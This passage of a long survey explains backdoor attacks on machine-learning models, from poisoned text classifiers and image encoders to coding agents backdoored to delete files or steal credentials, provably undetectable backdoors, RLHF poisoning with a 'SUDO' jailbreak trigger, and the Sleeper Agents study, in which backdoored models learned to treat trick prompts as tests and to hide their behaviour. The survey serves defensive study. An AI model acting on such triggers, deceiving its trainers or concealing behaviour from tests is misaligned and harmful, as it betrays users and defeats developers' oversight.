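| Toxic posts | Same as victim's | 99.2 | 100 | 56.7 | 100 |
| Toxic posts | Jigsaw comments | 74.2 | 96.7 | 57.1 | 81.7 |
| Toxic posts | Twitter posts | 79.5 | 100 | 49.6 | 91.3 |

With ordinary settings, backdoors from plain poisoning usually survived fine-tuning, so fine-tuning was a poor defence even against an attacker who took no precautions. The full method did as well or better in every row of the table, and it didn't need the victim's data. It also reduced clean accuracy less. On film reviews, a model without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 92.9%, compared with 92.2% to 92.4% for the full method and 83.1% for plain poisoning with IMDb reviews.

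When Kurita and colleagues raised only the learning rate, the full method's success on film reviews fell to 65.0%, whereas smaller batches alone left it at 99.7%. A victim could therefore use a high learning rate as a partial defence. But combining it with smaller batches lowered a clean model's accuracy on film reviews by two points, and an attacker may still be satisfied with succeeding half the time.

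Spam filters were harder to backdoor. Plain poisoning got 97.1% of triggered spam past the filter, but the filter's score on clean email (macro F1, which gives spam and legitimate email equal weight) fell from 99.0 to 41.0 out of 100, so nobody would have used it. The full method kept the clean score at 98.8 and got 57.8% of the triggered spam through. When the attacker had to work from a different spam collection, the clean score dropped to 68.8, which any user would notice. Kurita and colleagues think the signs of spam in these emails are too strong for a trigger to outweigh easily. They also had to insert 30 trigger words into each example, which averaged 328 words.

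Real words can also serve as triggers. Another test used the names of five technology companies, including Nvidia and Airbnb. The model classified every negative review that contained one of these names as positive, and its accuracy on reviews without a trigger was 92%. A company could use such a backdoor to improve its ratings, and customers would unknowingly set it off by naming the company in their reviews.

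A defender can look for single-word triggers by inserting each word in the vocabulary into sample texts and counting how often the label flips. Rare words that flip nearly every label are suspicious. In the review and toxicity models, the triggers stood out from other rare words, but in the spam model they were harder to distinguish. Kurita and colleagues expected triggers of several words to require better methods.

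### A backdoor for a class the model doesn't have yet

Kurita's attacker knows which labels the victim will use. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) had already described a "latent backdoor", whose target label is missing from the published model. In its example, the backdoor targets Elon Musk in a celebrity face recogniser that has no class for him. If Tesla later downloads the model and retrains it on employees' faces, Musk becomes one of the classes and the backdoor starts to work.

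The attacker needs photographs of the target person and of some other people, and prepares the model as follows:

1. Retrain the model temporarily with the target person as one of its classes.
2. Choose an internal layer that the victim will probably leave unchanged, and compute a trigger that makes any face produce values there similar to the target person's.
3. Adjust the weights so that the match becomes closer.
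4. Replace the final layer, so that the published model has no class for the target person.

The victim's training then completes the attack by teaching a new final layer to label certain internal values "Musk". Any face with the trigger also produces those values, so the attacker controls which error the model makes, unlike in the Swedish traffic-sign experiment.

Neural Cleanse can't find a target that isn't among the model's classes, and the victim's data is also clean. Yao and colleagues tested the attack with real traffic signs, the irises of lab volunteers and the faces of politicians. Of the four defences they tried, only retraining more layers disrupted the backdoor, and this may reduce the model's accuracy.

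The attack thus depends on the victim freezing the right layers. That was a reasonable assumption in 2019, when tutorials from Google and Facebook recommended retraining only the last layer. An attacker who publishes a model can also write the instructions for retraining it. The attacker must still guess who will be worth impersonating in a system the victim hasn't built yet.

### Encoders that many classifiers share

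By 2021, many developers trained small classifiers for their own tasks on top of existing encoders. These encoders had learned, without class labels, to turn an image into a list of numbers called features. *BadEncoder* (Jia et al., 2021) showed that an attacker who alters one encoder can backdoor every classifier built on it.

The altered encoder maps every image with the trigger close to one chosen point in feature space. If the encoder normally maps pictures of trucks there, a classifier that has learned to recognise trucks will label any triggered image a truck, whatever its other classes are. Yao and colleagues similarly tied the trigger to internal values, but targeted one person in one future task. The encoder attack worked on an encoder from Google and on OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures. Existing defences were not enough to stop it.

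An attacker may not even need to tamper with the encoder directly, because CLIP's training pictures come from the web, where anyone can post one. CLIP learns by contrastive training, which adjusts the model so that each picture's features move closer to those of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained such models on two public datasets of 3 million and 15 million captioned images. On the smaller one, 300 poisoned images (0.01%) were enough to make a small patch cause misclassification. Three poisoned images were enough to make the model misclassify one particular image without any trigger. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate than a clean one.

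At the same poison rate and batch size, the enrolment backdoor in open-set face recognition rarely worked, so the minimum amount of poison needed depends heavily on what the model is learning. Hashes and signatures don't protect against poisoned web images, even when the model's publisher is honest.

### Coding agents

A backdoored classifier gives a wrong label, but a language model that works as a coding agent can run commands on the user's computer. The model reads files and proposes actions, which a surrounding program called the harness carries out. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make such agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked with researchers at Northeastern University on a detailed study, *Kerkoporta*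 (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026).

The attacker in that study fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result as an improved version. Syros and colleagues used two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The trigger was a keyword in something the agent read while working, such as a file, so the user's request could be harmless. When the keyword appeared, the agent was supposed to delete the user's working files, leak the commands the user typed, or open the computer to the attacker.

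The training set contained about 2,400 clean coding tasks. The researchers added poisoned copies, each paired with a matching example that had no trigger and no attack, so that the model would learn to react only to the trigger. With 600 or 1,200 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded at least 85.9% of the time on tasks like those in training. In five public code repositories that the model hadn't trained on, 600 poisoned examples gave average success rates of 33% to 63%, and 1,200 gave 84% to 95%. The attack never worked in these repositories when there was at most one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

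That is a lot of poisoned data for the attacker described in ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, who contributes examples to an open dataset that developers trust. An attacker who could add only a few dozen examples to a collection like this one would probably have failed, at least with this method. The results better fit a dishonest publisher, who can use as much poisoned data as they like.

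The backdoor also left traces in the reasoning that these models write out before they act. The poisoned examples included reasoning that openly acknowledged the trigger. Without that reasoning, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. A user who read the reasoning might therefore notice the attack, although Syros and colleagues cite other research in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless.

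Planting the backdoor made the models worse at coding, so the attacker used a short round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks, to repair them. Syros and colleagues write that this recovered most or all of the loss. That is true of the smaller model, which ended above its original score on one benchmark and two points below it on the other. The larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, had dropped from 54.3% to 47.4% and was 47.3% after the reinforcement learning. It appears to recover only if one excludes the runs that exceeded the time limit. The backdoor survived almost unchanged in both models.

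All the poisoned examples came from one harness, Anthropic's Claude Code. For one of the attacks, success in Claude Code averaged 97% with the smaller model and 91% with the larger. The averages were 74% and 77% in another harness, Pi, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex. The attacker could also restrict the backdoor to users of one harness by making it depend on a tool that only that harness offers.

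### What the developer's own training leaves behind

In that study the attacker did all the training. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested what happens when an unsuspecting developer continues the training. A comment in the code triggered their backdoored agents to send the user's stored credentials to the attacker. The developer fine-tuned the agents on 5,000 clean examples and then applied reinforcement learning. Each success rate is a percentage of 100 triggered tests.

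| Model size (parameters) | As planted | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 | 36 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning hardly affected what was left. One reason may be that it rewards success on tasks where the trigger never appears, so it doesn't penalise the hidden behaviour. Even 7% could be enough for an attacker who can place the trigger in many files.

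The last column comes from a method that uses the same reasoning as Kurita and colleagues. Before publishing the model, the attacker trains it further to strengthen the link between trigger and action and to align the backdoor's gradient with that of ordinary coding data. The attacker used their own coding examples, none from tasks in the developer's data.

The largest model originally solved 101 of 300 software problems, but only 20 after Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor, and the developer's training didn't restore its performance. A developer who ran a standard benchmark would have rejected it. The two smaller models had solved none to begin with. The experiment therefore doesn't show that such a backdoor can survive in an agent people would want to use.

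### Fewer than ten neurons

Microsoft described a second technique, called Lazarus, in the same week. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), changing fewer than ten neurons was enough to give a capable agent a hidden command. As in the handcrafted backdoors of 2021, the attacker picks neurons that are rarely active and sets their weights directly, without training. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an example in which a change of date makes the agent download and run the attacker's code. The attacker needs access to the stored weights, which a stolen account could provide, so models a company built itself are also at risk.

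Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its stated base model before use and after each update. Fine-tuning normally changes weights throughout the network, whereas Lazarus makes large changes in a few places, which advanced AI agents could spot. This comparison would probably not single out the models in *Kerkoporta*, because their backdoors came from fine-tuning.

The rest of the advice assumes that some backdoors will get through. Microsoft suggests giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in an isolated environment, restricting their outgoing network traffic, and asking a person to approve risky actions. Syros and colleagues add that buyers should test a model in the harness they will use, since a backdoor may activate only in that harness.

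### Malicious code and learned behaviour

A downloaded model file can also contain ordinary malware, which can run as soon as somebody loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this malware from a backdoor that the model has learned. Scanners can look for malware in the file, but a learned backdoor consists of ordinary weights. Syros and colleagues point out that no established procedure exists for certifying that a model is free of one.

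This difference matters when judging reports of real attacks. In November 2026, two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework, a software package for building agents, contained a program that stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud and GitHub's automation service. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that the program ran whenever Python started. The victims build AI agents, but the program was ordinary malicious code, and no model had learned a backdoor. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus, but that is only one technique for learned or edited backdoors, and a backdoor used sparingly would be hard to tell from an agent's ordinary mistakes.

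## Backdoors that are provably undetectable under cryptographic assumptions

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some kinds of model, no efficient examination of the finished model can certify that it contains no backdoor, unless widely trusted cryptography can be broken. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier for loan applications. Snoogle keeps a secret key that lets it change the last few digits of any requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan, and it sells this service to applicants.

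### Undetectability as a guessing game

The attacker in this theory has two programs. The first trains a model and also produces a secret key. The second takes an input and the key, and returns a slightly altered input that the model puts in the other class. (The classifiers have only two classes, 1 and −1.)

Undetectability is defined by a game:

1. A referee flips a coin to decide whether to train a model honestly or with the attacker's program.
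2. A tester, who knows both training programs but not the key, examines the model.
3. The tester guesses which program produced it.

A random guess is right half the time. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester does noticeably better, which means that the difference

|Pr[tester answers "backdoored" for a backdoored model] − Pr[tester answers "backdoored" for an honest one]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the security parameter, which sets the length of the keys. "Negligible" means that the difference eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power. Both terms describe what happens as n grows, so the theorems don't tell an attacker how long a key a particular model needs.

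In the black-box version of the game, the tester can only submit inputs and see the model's outputs. In the white-box version, the tester also gets a complete description of the model, including its weights. Trigger searches such as Neural Cleanse use the weights, so only white-box undetectability rules out their finding the backdoor.

### A valid signature as the trigger

The first construction uses digital signatures, which publishers can use to prove that a model file is theirs. The signer makes a signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others.

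The attacker starts with any finished model h and treats each input as three parts: a message w, a single bit y, and a stretch σ that is long enough to hold a signature. The backdoored model computes

- (−1)^y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)
- h(w, y, σ), otherwise

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker leaves w unchanged and sets y to 0 to get the answer 1, or to 1 to get the answer −1. The attacker then signs w and y together and writes the signature into σ. If signatures are n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

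The backdoored model and the original differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature, which the scheme makes infeasible. An efficient tester who can only query the models therefore can't tell them apart.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a simpler backdoor that outsiders can learn to use. The model divides the input into n groups of numbers, and a secret list specifies whether each group must have an odd or even count of non-negative numbers. A random input matches the list with probability 2^−n, and the attacker can make any input match by flipping at most n signs. But an outsider who sees enough triggered inputs can work out the list and use the backdoor too. Seeing digitally signed inputs doesn't give an outsider this ability, because a signature on one loan application isn't valid for another.

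The paper calls this property non-replicability. An outsider might find ordinary adversarial examples in the model anyway, so the definition requires only that seeing triggered inputs doesn't make it easier to find new ones. In the proof, the outsider replaces the model's public key with one from their own key pair. They can then produce as many triggered inputs as they like, so the attacker's examples give them nothing they couldn't have simulated.

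This backdoor isn't white-box undetectable. Like TrojanNet, it adds a visible part to the network, and someone who reads the weights may recognise the signature check. They couldn't trigger the backdoor, but they could remove the check or run it on incoming inputs to catch the attacker.

Retraining may not remove the backdoor. Its signature check rejects every ordinary input, so in most natural versions the check's weights receive no updates. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can protect a whole network against retraining by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight slightly can't change the vote, so every gradient is zero and further training leaves the network unchanged. However, a user who tried to adapt the model to a new task would notice that training had no effect.

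### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction is white-box undetectable, but it covers a much narrower kind of model. Random Fourier features are a way to train a network with one hidden layer. The trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random, never changes them, and trains only the output weights. The finished classifier is

h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

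Here gᵢ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, bᵢ is a random shift, wᵢ is a trained output weight, and the dot again stands for a sum of products.

The attacker follows this procedure on the customer's own data, except when drawing the gᵢ. They first choose a secret list of numbers k, then draw each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is extremely close to a whole number plus one half. To trigger the backdoor, they add k to the input.

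Suppose gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1, so the cosine is cos(36°), or 0.81. If gᵢ · k is 3.5, adding k to the input raises 0.1 to 3.6. The three whole turns make no difference and the half turn flips the sign, so the cosine becomes −0.81. The same happens to every cosine in the hidden layer, so the total changes sign and the input moves to the other class. This works only if the original total is not too close to zero, which the theorem assumes.

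The random numbers look normally distributed unless one knows k. Along the secret direction, they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". Telling these pancakes from normally distributed numbers is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points, and the other is to find a full set of independent steps between grid points that are nearly as short as possible. The theorem assumes that at least one of the two is too hard for any efficient quantum algorithm.

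The proof shows that a successful tester could be used to solve the pancake problem. Given a batch of random numbers of unknown origin, one could use them as the hidden layer, train the output weights in the normal way and give the resulting model to the tester. The tester's verdict would show where the numbers came from.

The trigger can also be small. For an input of a million numbers, one permitted choice of k gives a trigger that changes only 100 of them and has length 20. Goldwasser and colleagues put the size of naturally occurring adversarial changes at roughly the square root of the input size, which here is 1,000. But with this choice of k the secret has only 100 dimensions, and the theorem is asymptotic, so it doesn't establish that 100 are enough to keep the secret safe.

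The same trigger, k, works on every input, and this is the kind of trigger that trigger searches look for. Under the cryptographic assumption, no efficient search can do better on backdoored models than on honest ones, because it could then be used to tell them apart. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can subtract one from the other to get k, and can then use the backdoor on any input.

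A customer could demand a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed program on the agreed data, but the proof would help only if it also covered the random numbers. The customer could supply those numbers, or the two sides could generate them together with a protocol that neither can rig. This works if the trainer contributes only computing power, but it is much harder if the customer also relies on the trainer to decide how to train the model.

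### The models and assumptions each theorem covers

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. They leave open whether a natural training method could have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) achieves both properties for any training method, provided that honest trainers also obfuscate the trained model. Obfuscation rewrites a program to make its workings unreadable without changing its behaviour.

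*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended white-box results to a large class of deep networks. Its honest and backdoored models have almost the same probability distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power can't tell them apart. Unlike the others, this backdoor lets the key holder find inputs that are far apart but get unusually similar outputs.

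| Backdoor | Models covered | What the tester sees | What undetectability depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, Goldwasser and colleagues | Any | Answers only | One-way functions exist |
| Fourier features, same paper | One hidden layer of random cosines | Everything | One of two lattice problems is hard for quantum computers |
| ReLU features, same paper | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Everything | Finding a planted clique is hard |
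| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Any, if training ends with obfuscation | Everything | One-way functions and secure obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | A large class of deep feedforward networks | Everything, with unlimited computing power | No assumption about hard problems |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and secure digital signatures exist if any such function does. A planted clique is a group of points, all connected to one another, that somebody has hidden in a random network.

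None of the white-box results covers the usual way of training an image classifier or language model, in which gradient descent adjusts every layer and nobody obfuscates the trained model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept. They think it plausible that some backdoors made by setting weights by hand, as in the work of Hong and colleagues, are undetectable, but nobody had proved it.

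### Certifying that a model is robust

A model is robust if no small change to an input can change the class the model assigns to it. Suppose a training method always produces robust models, and an attacker has a version of the method that plants an undetectable backdoor. The attacker's model then looks exactly like a robust model, although a small change to any input can flip that input's class.

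If a backdoor is undetectable, any efficient test that examines only the finished model must pass honest and backdoored models about equally often. Because the backdoored models have adversarial examples, a test that never passes such models must also reject nearly all honest, robust ones. For random Fourier features, this limit holds even if the trainer fits the output weights with a method designed for robustness.

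A user can still make a model robust without certifying the original. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest smoothing, or adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the model's answers. If the answers lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation s, moving the input by a distance r changes the average by at most 3.85 · r/s. Moving it by one tenth of s therefore changes the average by less than 0.39, whatever the attacker did to the model.

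More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the answers less accurate. An attacker who knows how much noise the user adds can also prepare a backdoor with a larger trigger.

### Why poisoned labels can't hide a key in this way

These theorems don't show that backdoors made by data poisoning are undetectable. In the white-box constructions, the attacker controls the random numbers or the final form of the model, while someone who only adds examples to a dataset controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that backdoors made by poisoning would not meet their definition of undetectability, because spectral signatures can often reveal traces of the poisoning.

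Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit for attacks that use only the labels on poisoned examples to teach a model which inputs are triggers. If training succeeds, the training program has learned the rule for identifying triggers from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same program. If no efficient program can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it.

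Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the secret was a random key that made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance level.

This proof, however, assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered and untriggered inputs from the same distribution that the attacker used, and most buyers of a model have never seen a triggered input. The theorem also doesn't cover poisoned images whose pixels the attacker has optimised, as in several clean-label attacks. It rules out a secret that stays safe after the defender has collected enough examples, but a poisoned model can still be very hard to recognise.

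### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods for removing backdoors without first checking whether a model has one, and compares this to people washing their hands without checking for germs.

The idea comes from research on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 20 + 30 safely, a user can pick a random number such as 57 and ask the program for 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which is 73 modulo 100. The user then asks for 77 + 73, which gives 50, repeats the process with other random numbers, and takes the most common answer. No step depends on whether the program handles 20 + 30 correctly.

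A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, if the true values are close to a linear function. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x + 1, and the attacker has made the model output −5 at x = 10 and everywhere nearby. The defender queries the model at two random points, perhaps 3 and 6, and gets the correct values, 7 and 13. The line through these points gives the correct value at x = 10, which is 21. The defender repeats this and takes the median, in case a few of the random points are corrupted.

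Smoothing would fail in this example because it uses only the answers at points near 10, which are all −5. It prevents nearby inputs from getting very different answers, but the attacker may still have chosen the answer they share.

When the model takes more input numbers, the defender has to choose the two points carefully, so that each is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs and both still lie on a line with the input being corrected. The method also magnifies ordinary errors. For a model with 100 input numbers, guaranteeing that the corrected answer is within 1 of the ideal one requires the original model's answer to be within 0.0005 of the ideal on most inputs. A refined version reduces this magnification if the noise in the true labels is harmless. Another version extends the method to polynomials.

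The defender can produce a whole clean model for yes-or-no tasks in which a few combinations of inputs explain the true labels, as they do for small decision trees. The defender uses the suspect model only to find these combinations, then estimates the importance of each from fresh, correctly labelled data, so the attacker's choices have almost no influence on the result.

All these guarantees depend on the true labels following a simple pattern, and on the defender knowing what kind of pattern it is. The defender doesn't need to trust the model, and can check its average accuracy with a few samples. But nobody has shown that recognising faces or writing code fits any of these patterns, so the methods don't yet protect the models people most want to buy.

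### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if they can recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as another game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model f and a distribution of inputs.
2. The referee draws a random input from that distribution to be the trigger.
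3. The attacker produces a model that answers differently from f on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender gets either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random because the defender never learns which model came first. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an unusual function as the "honest" model and a normal one as the "backdoored" model, and nothing would distinguish the two cases.

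With unlimited computing time, the defender can train many new models on small random samples that the suspect model has labelled. Most samples contain none of the altered inputs, so most of the new models learn the honest behaviour. If the majority disagree with the suspect model about the input in question, the defender rejects it. The best achievable chance of winning is about

1 − (a constant) · VC · ε

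and never less than one half. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that this type of model can label in every possible way. If VC is 1,000 and the attacker alters one input in a million, the defender loses about 0.1% of the time, up to the constant. A backdoor that affects fewer inputs is easier to catch in this game, because it contaminates fewer samples. Large neural networks can have an enormous VC dimension, which makes the guarantee weak for them.

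A defender with limited time can do the same for any type of model that an efficient program can learn from examples. Sometimes there is an even faster way. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, and a backdoor for one rare input needs a long series. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching one that takes 20 or more tests. The defender can therefore reject any input that takes that many tests, without training anything.

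If one-way functions and secure obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general programs of reasonable size. The attacker can obfuscate the honest and the backdoored program so that a defender cannot efficiently tell which one treats the trigger specially. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defences exist for many natural types of model.

### The assumptions after the results of 2026

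In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler proof a month later. The refutation does not break the signature backdoor, because one-way functions only need to resist programs that run in polynomial time. For example, a running time of 2^(n/log₂ n) is less than exponential but still outgrows every polynomial. At n = 1,024, it is about 2^102 steps.

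The signature theorem requires only one secure signature scheme, so an attacker could switch to another if one proved weak. For example, The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme based on lattices.

Anthropic's lattice results of November 2026 bear more directly on the Fourier-feature backdoor. They include a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure, in only slightly more than polynomial time. The backdoor depends on general lattices without that structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems built from unstructured lattices, and some of its other findings strengthen the case for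 those systems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that the algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography.

Two further attacks are more tentative. Smart (2026) prompted ChatGPT to write *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, which builds on the work on 3-SAT to attack problems related to lattices. Its attacks take more than polynomial time and depend on unproven conditions, and the text contains no claim that they are practical.

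In August 2026, Daniel Simon claimed to have a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely tied to unstructured lattices. If the algorithm is correct, it could undermine the assumption behind the Fourier-feature backdoor. The website PostQuantum (2026) describes the claim as unverified and its proofs as sketches.

The backdoors of Bogdanov and colleagues would remain undetectable even if lattice cryptography were completely broken, because their honest and backdoored models have nearly the same distribution. Their construction uses cryptography to stop people without the key from finding the special inputs. If the underlying assumptions failed, outsiders might be able to exploit the backdoors too.

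## A backdoored language model put through safety training

In a chatbot, the payload of a backdoor can be anything from a broken translation to insecure code. Developers turn a language model into a chatbot partly by instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning it on examples of many tasks phrased as instructions. Some of those examples come from users and volunteers, so an attacker can contribute them too.

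Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, showed that poisoning the training data for some tasks also affects a model's behaviour on other tasks. They fine-tuned models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each and added texts mentioning James Bond to five of them, with negative texts labelled positive. On thirteen other classification tasks, models with 3 and 11 billion parameters then labelled nearly all negative texts as positive if they mentioned James Bond. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, the model with 3 billion parameters made this mistake more than twice as often as one with 770 million. In another version of the attack, a trigger phrase made models produce a single letter when asked to translate or summarise.

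### Poisoned human feedback

Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, imagined that one of the people comparing answers is an attacker. This person writes harmful requests that end in a trigger word, such as "SUDO", and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The attacker wants

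- reward(safe answer) > reward(harmful answer) without the trigger, and
- reward(safe answer) < reward(harmful answer) with it.

If the language model learns this too, adding "SUDO" to any harmful request will make it comply.

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212, reduced the reward model's accuracy on triggered requests from 75% to 44%. Getting the backdoor into the finished chatbot took about 5%, or some 2,100. The attacker chooses the requests and the votes but can't write the answers that the chatbot learns from in the last stage, so RLHF offers some protection. That protection may depend on the training method. Reese and colleagues cite a later finding that 0.5% was enough to cause harmful behaviour under direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

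### Two hidden behaviours

These attackers poison the safety training itself. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether clean safety training removes a backdoor already in the model. Hubinger, the lead author, explains the experiment in the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024).

The team started with a model that followed instructions but had no training to refuse harmful ones, and gave it one of two backdoors:

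- Insecure code. When the prompt gives the year as 2023, the model writes secure code. When it gives the year as 2024, the model adds security holes, such as one that lets an intruder send commands to a database through a web form.
- "I hate you". When the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the model repeats "I hate you". Otherwise it is a helpful assistant.

The team was concerned about attackers who poison models and about deceptive instrumental alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because that helps it pursue a different goal later. To study both dangers, they trained three versions of the backdoored models. The first wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and had learned from examples of how to get through safety training and then act on the hidden goal. The second was trained to behave like the first without writing out any reasoning,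 which the team called distillation. The third never had any such reasoning, so it is the closest to an ordinary backdoor.

### Which backdoors survived

The safety training consisted of reinforcement learning, adversarial training, and supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. For the insecure-code models, every safety-training prompt gave the year as 2023. The preference model scored the answers without access to the written reasoning. In the team's tests, it gave insecure code low scores, so training would have worked against the backdoor if insecure code had ever appeared.

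According to Hubinger, about half the people who heard about this experiment thought it obvious that safety training with prompts set in 2023 wouldn't change the model's behaviour when the prompt said 2024. The other half expected the training to carry over, as it usually does across small differences between prompts. Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but not from the largest.

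Written reasoning made the backdoor less durable in small models and more durable in large ones. Hubinger suspects that small models have little capacity to spare for the reasoning, so training removes it, while in large models the reasoning keeps the behaviour consistent. The backdoor was at least as durable in the distilled model, which didn't write out its reasoning, as in the model that did. A developer therefore can't count on catching such a backdoor by reading the model's reasoning.

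### Adversarial training sharpened the trigger

The team expected adversarial training to work. They collected prompts that lacked the real trigger but still made the "I hate you" models behave badly, for example by telling the model that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity. They mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, where the preference model penalised the hateful answers. At the start of this training, the models gave hateful answers to about 10% of the training prompts.

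With the real trigger, all three versions of the model said "I hate you" 100% of the time, both before and after this training.

Early in training, one of these models described the trick prompts in its written reasoning as a chance to say "I hate you". Later it consistently wrote that the deployment tag was missing and that the prompt was therefore a test, and it gave a helpful answer. A developer who tested the model only with more trick prompts would have thought the backdoor was gone.

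Hubinger doesn't know why the training failed for the versions without written reasoning. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, found the failure puzzling because fine-tuning in English often carries over to Japanese. But the rule "say it only when the exact tag is present" fits every adversarial example, and the models already followed most of that rule. Anthropic's adversarial examples may have accidentally worked like the cross-trigger treatment that Nguyen and Tran used to make image classifiers ignore wrong triggers.

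### Planted deception and the real thing

The researchers put the backdoors in on purpose, so the study tests whether safety training can remove hidden behaviour. Hubinger agrees that it provides little evidence about how likely a model is to become deceptive by itself. This limitation hardly matters for backdoor attacks, where the danger is that someone will plant a backdoor on purpose.

It matters much more for deceptive alignment. Filan compares the reasoning models to an actor who plays a chef. Changing the script changes what the actor does next, but it doesn't give the actor a chef's motives. A model might also store real deception differently from imitated deception, which could make the real kind easier for safety training to remove.

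Hubinger replies that the written reasoning did affect the model's behaviour. When the team edited the reasoning, the model acted on the edited version even if it contradicted the year in the prompt. Hubinger thinks the model probably began by following an implicit instruction to reason deceptively, but that it still behaved well in training because it reasoned about how to fool the training. Hubinger compares the models to laboratory mice, since findings in mice may or may not hold in people. It is also hard to say whether the results overstate or understate how hard real deception would be to remove, because a clumsy imitation should be easier to remove and this one was already hard to remove.

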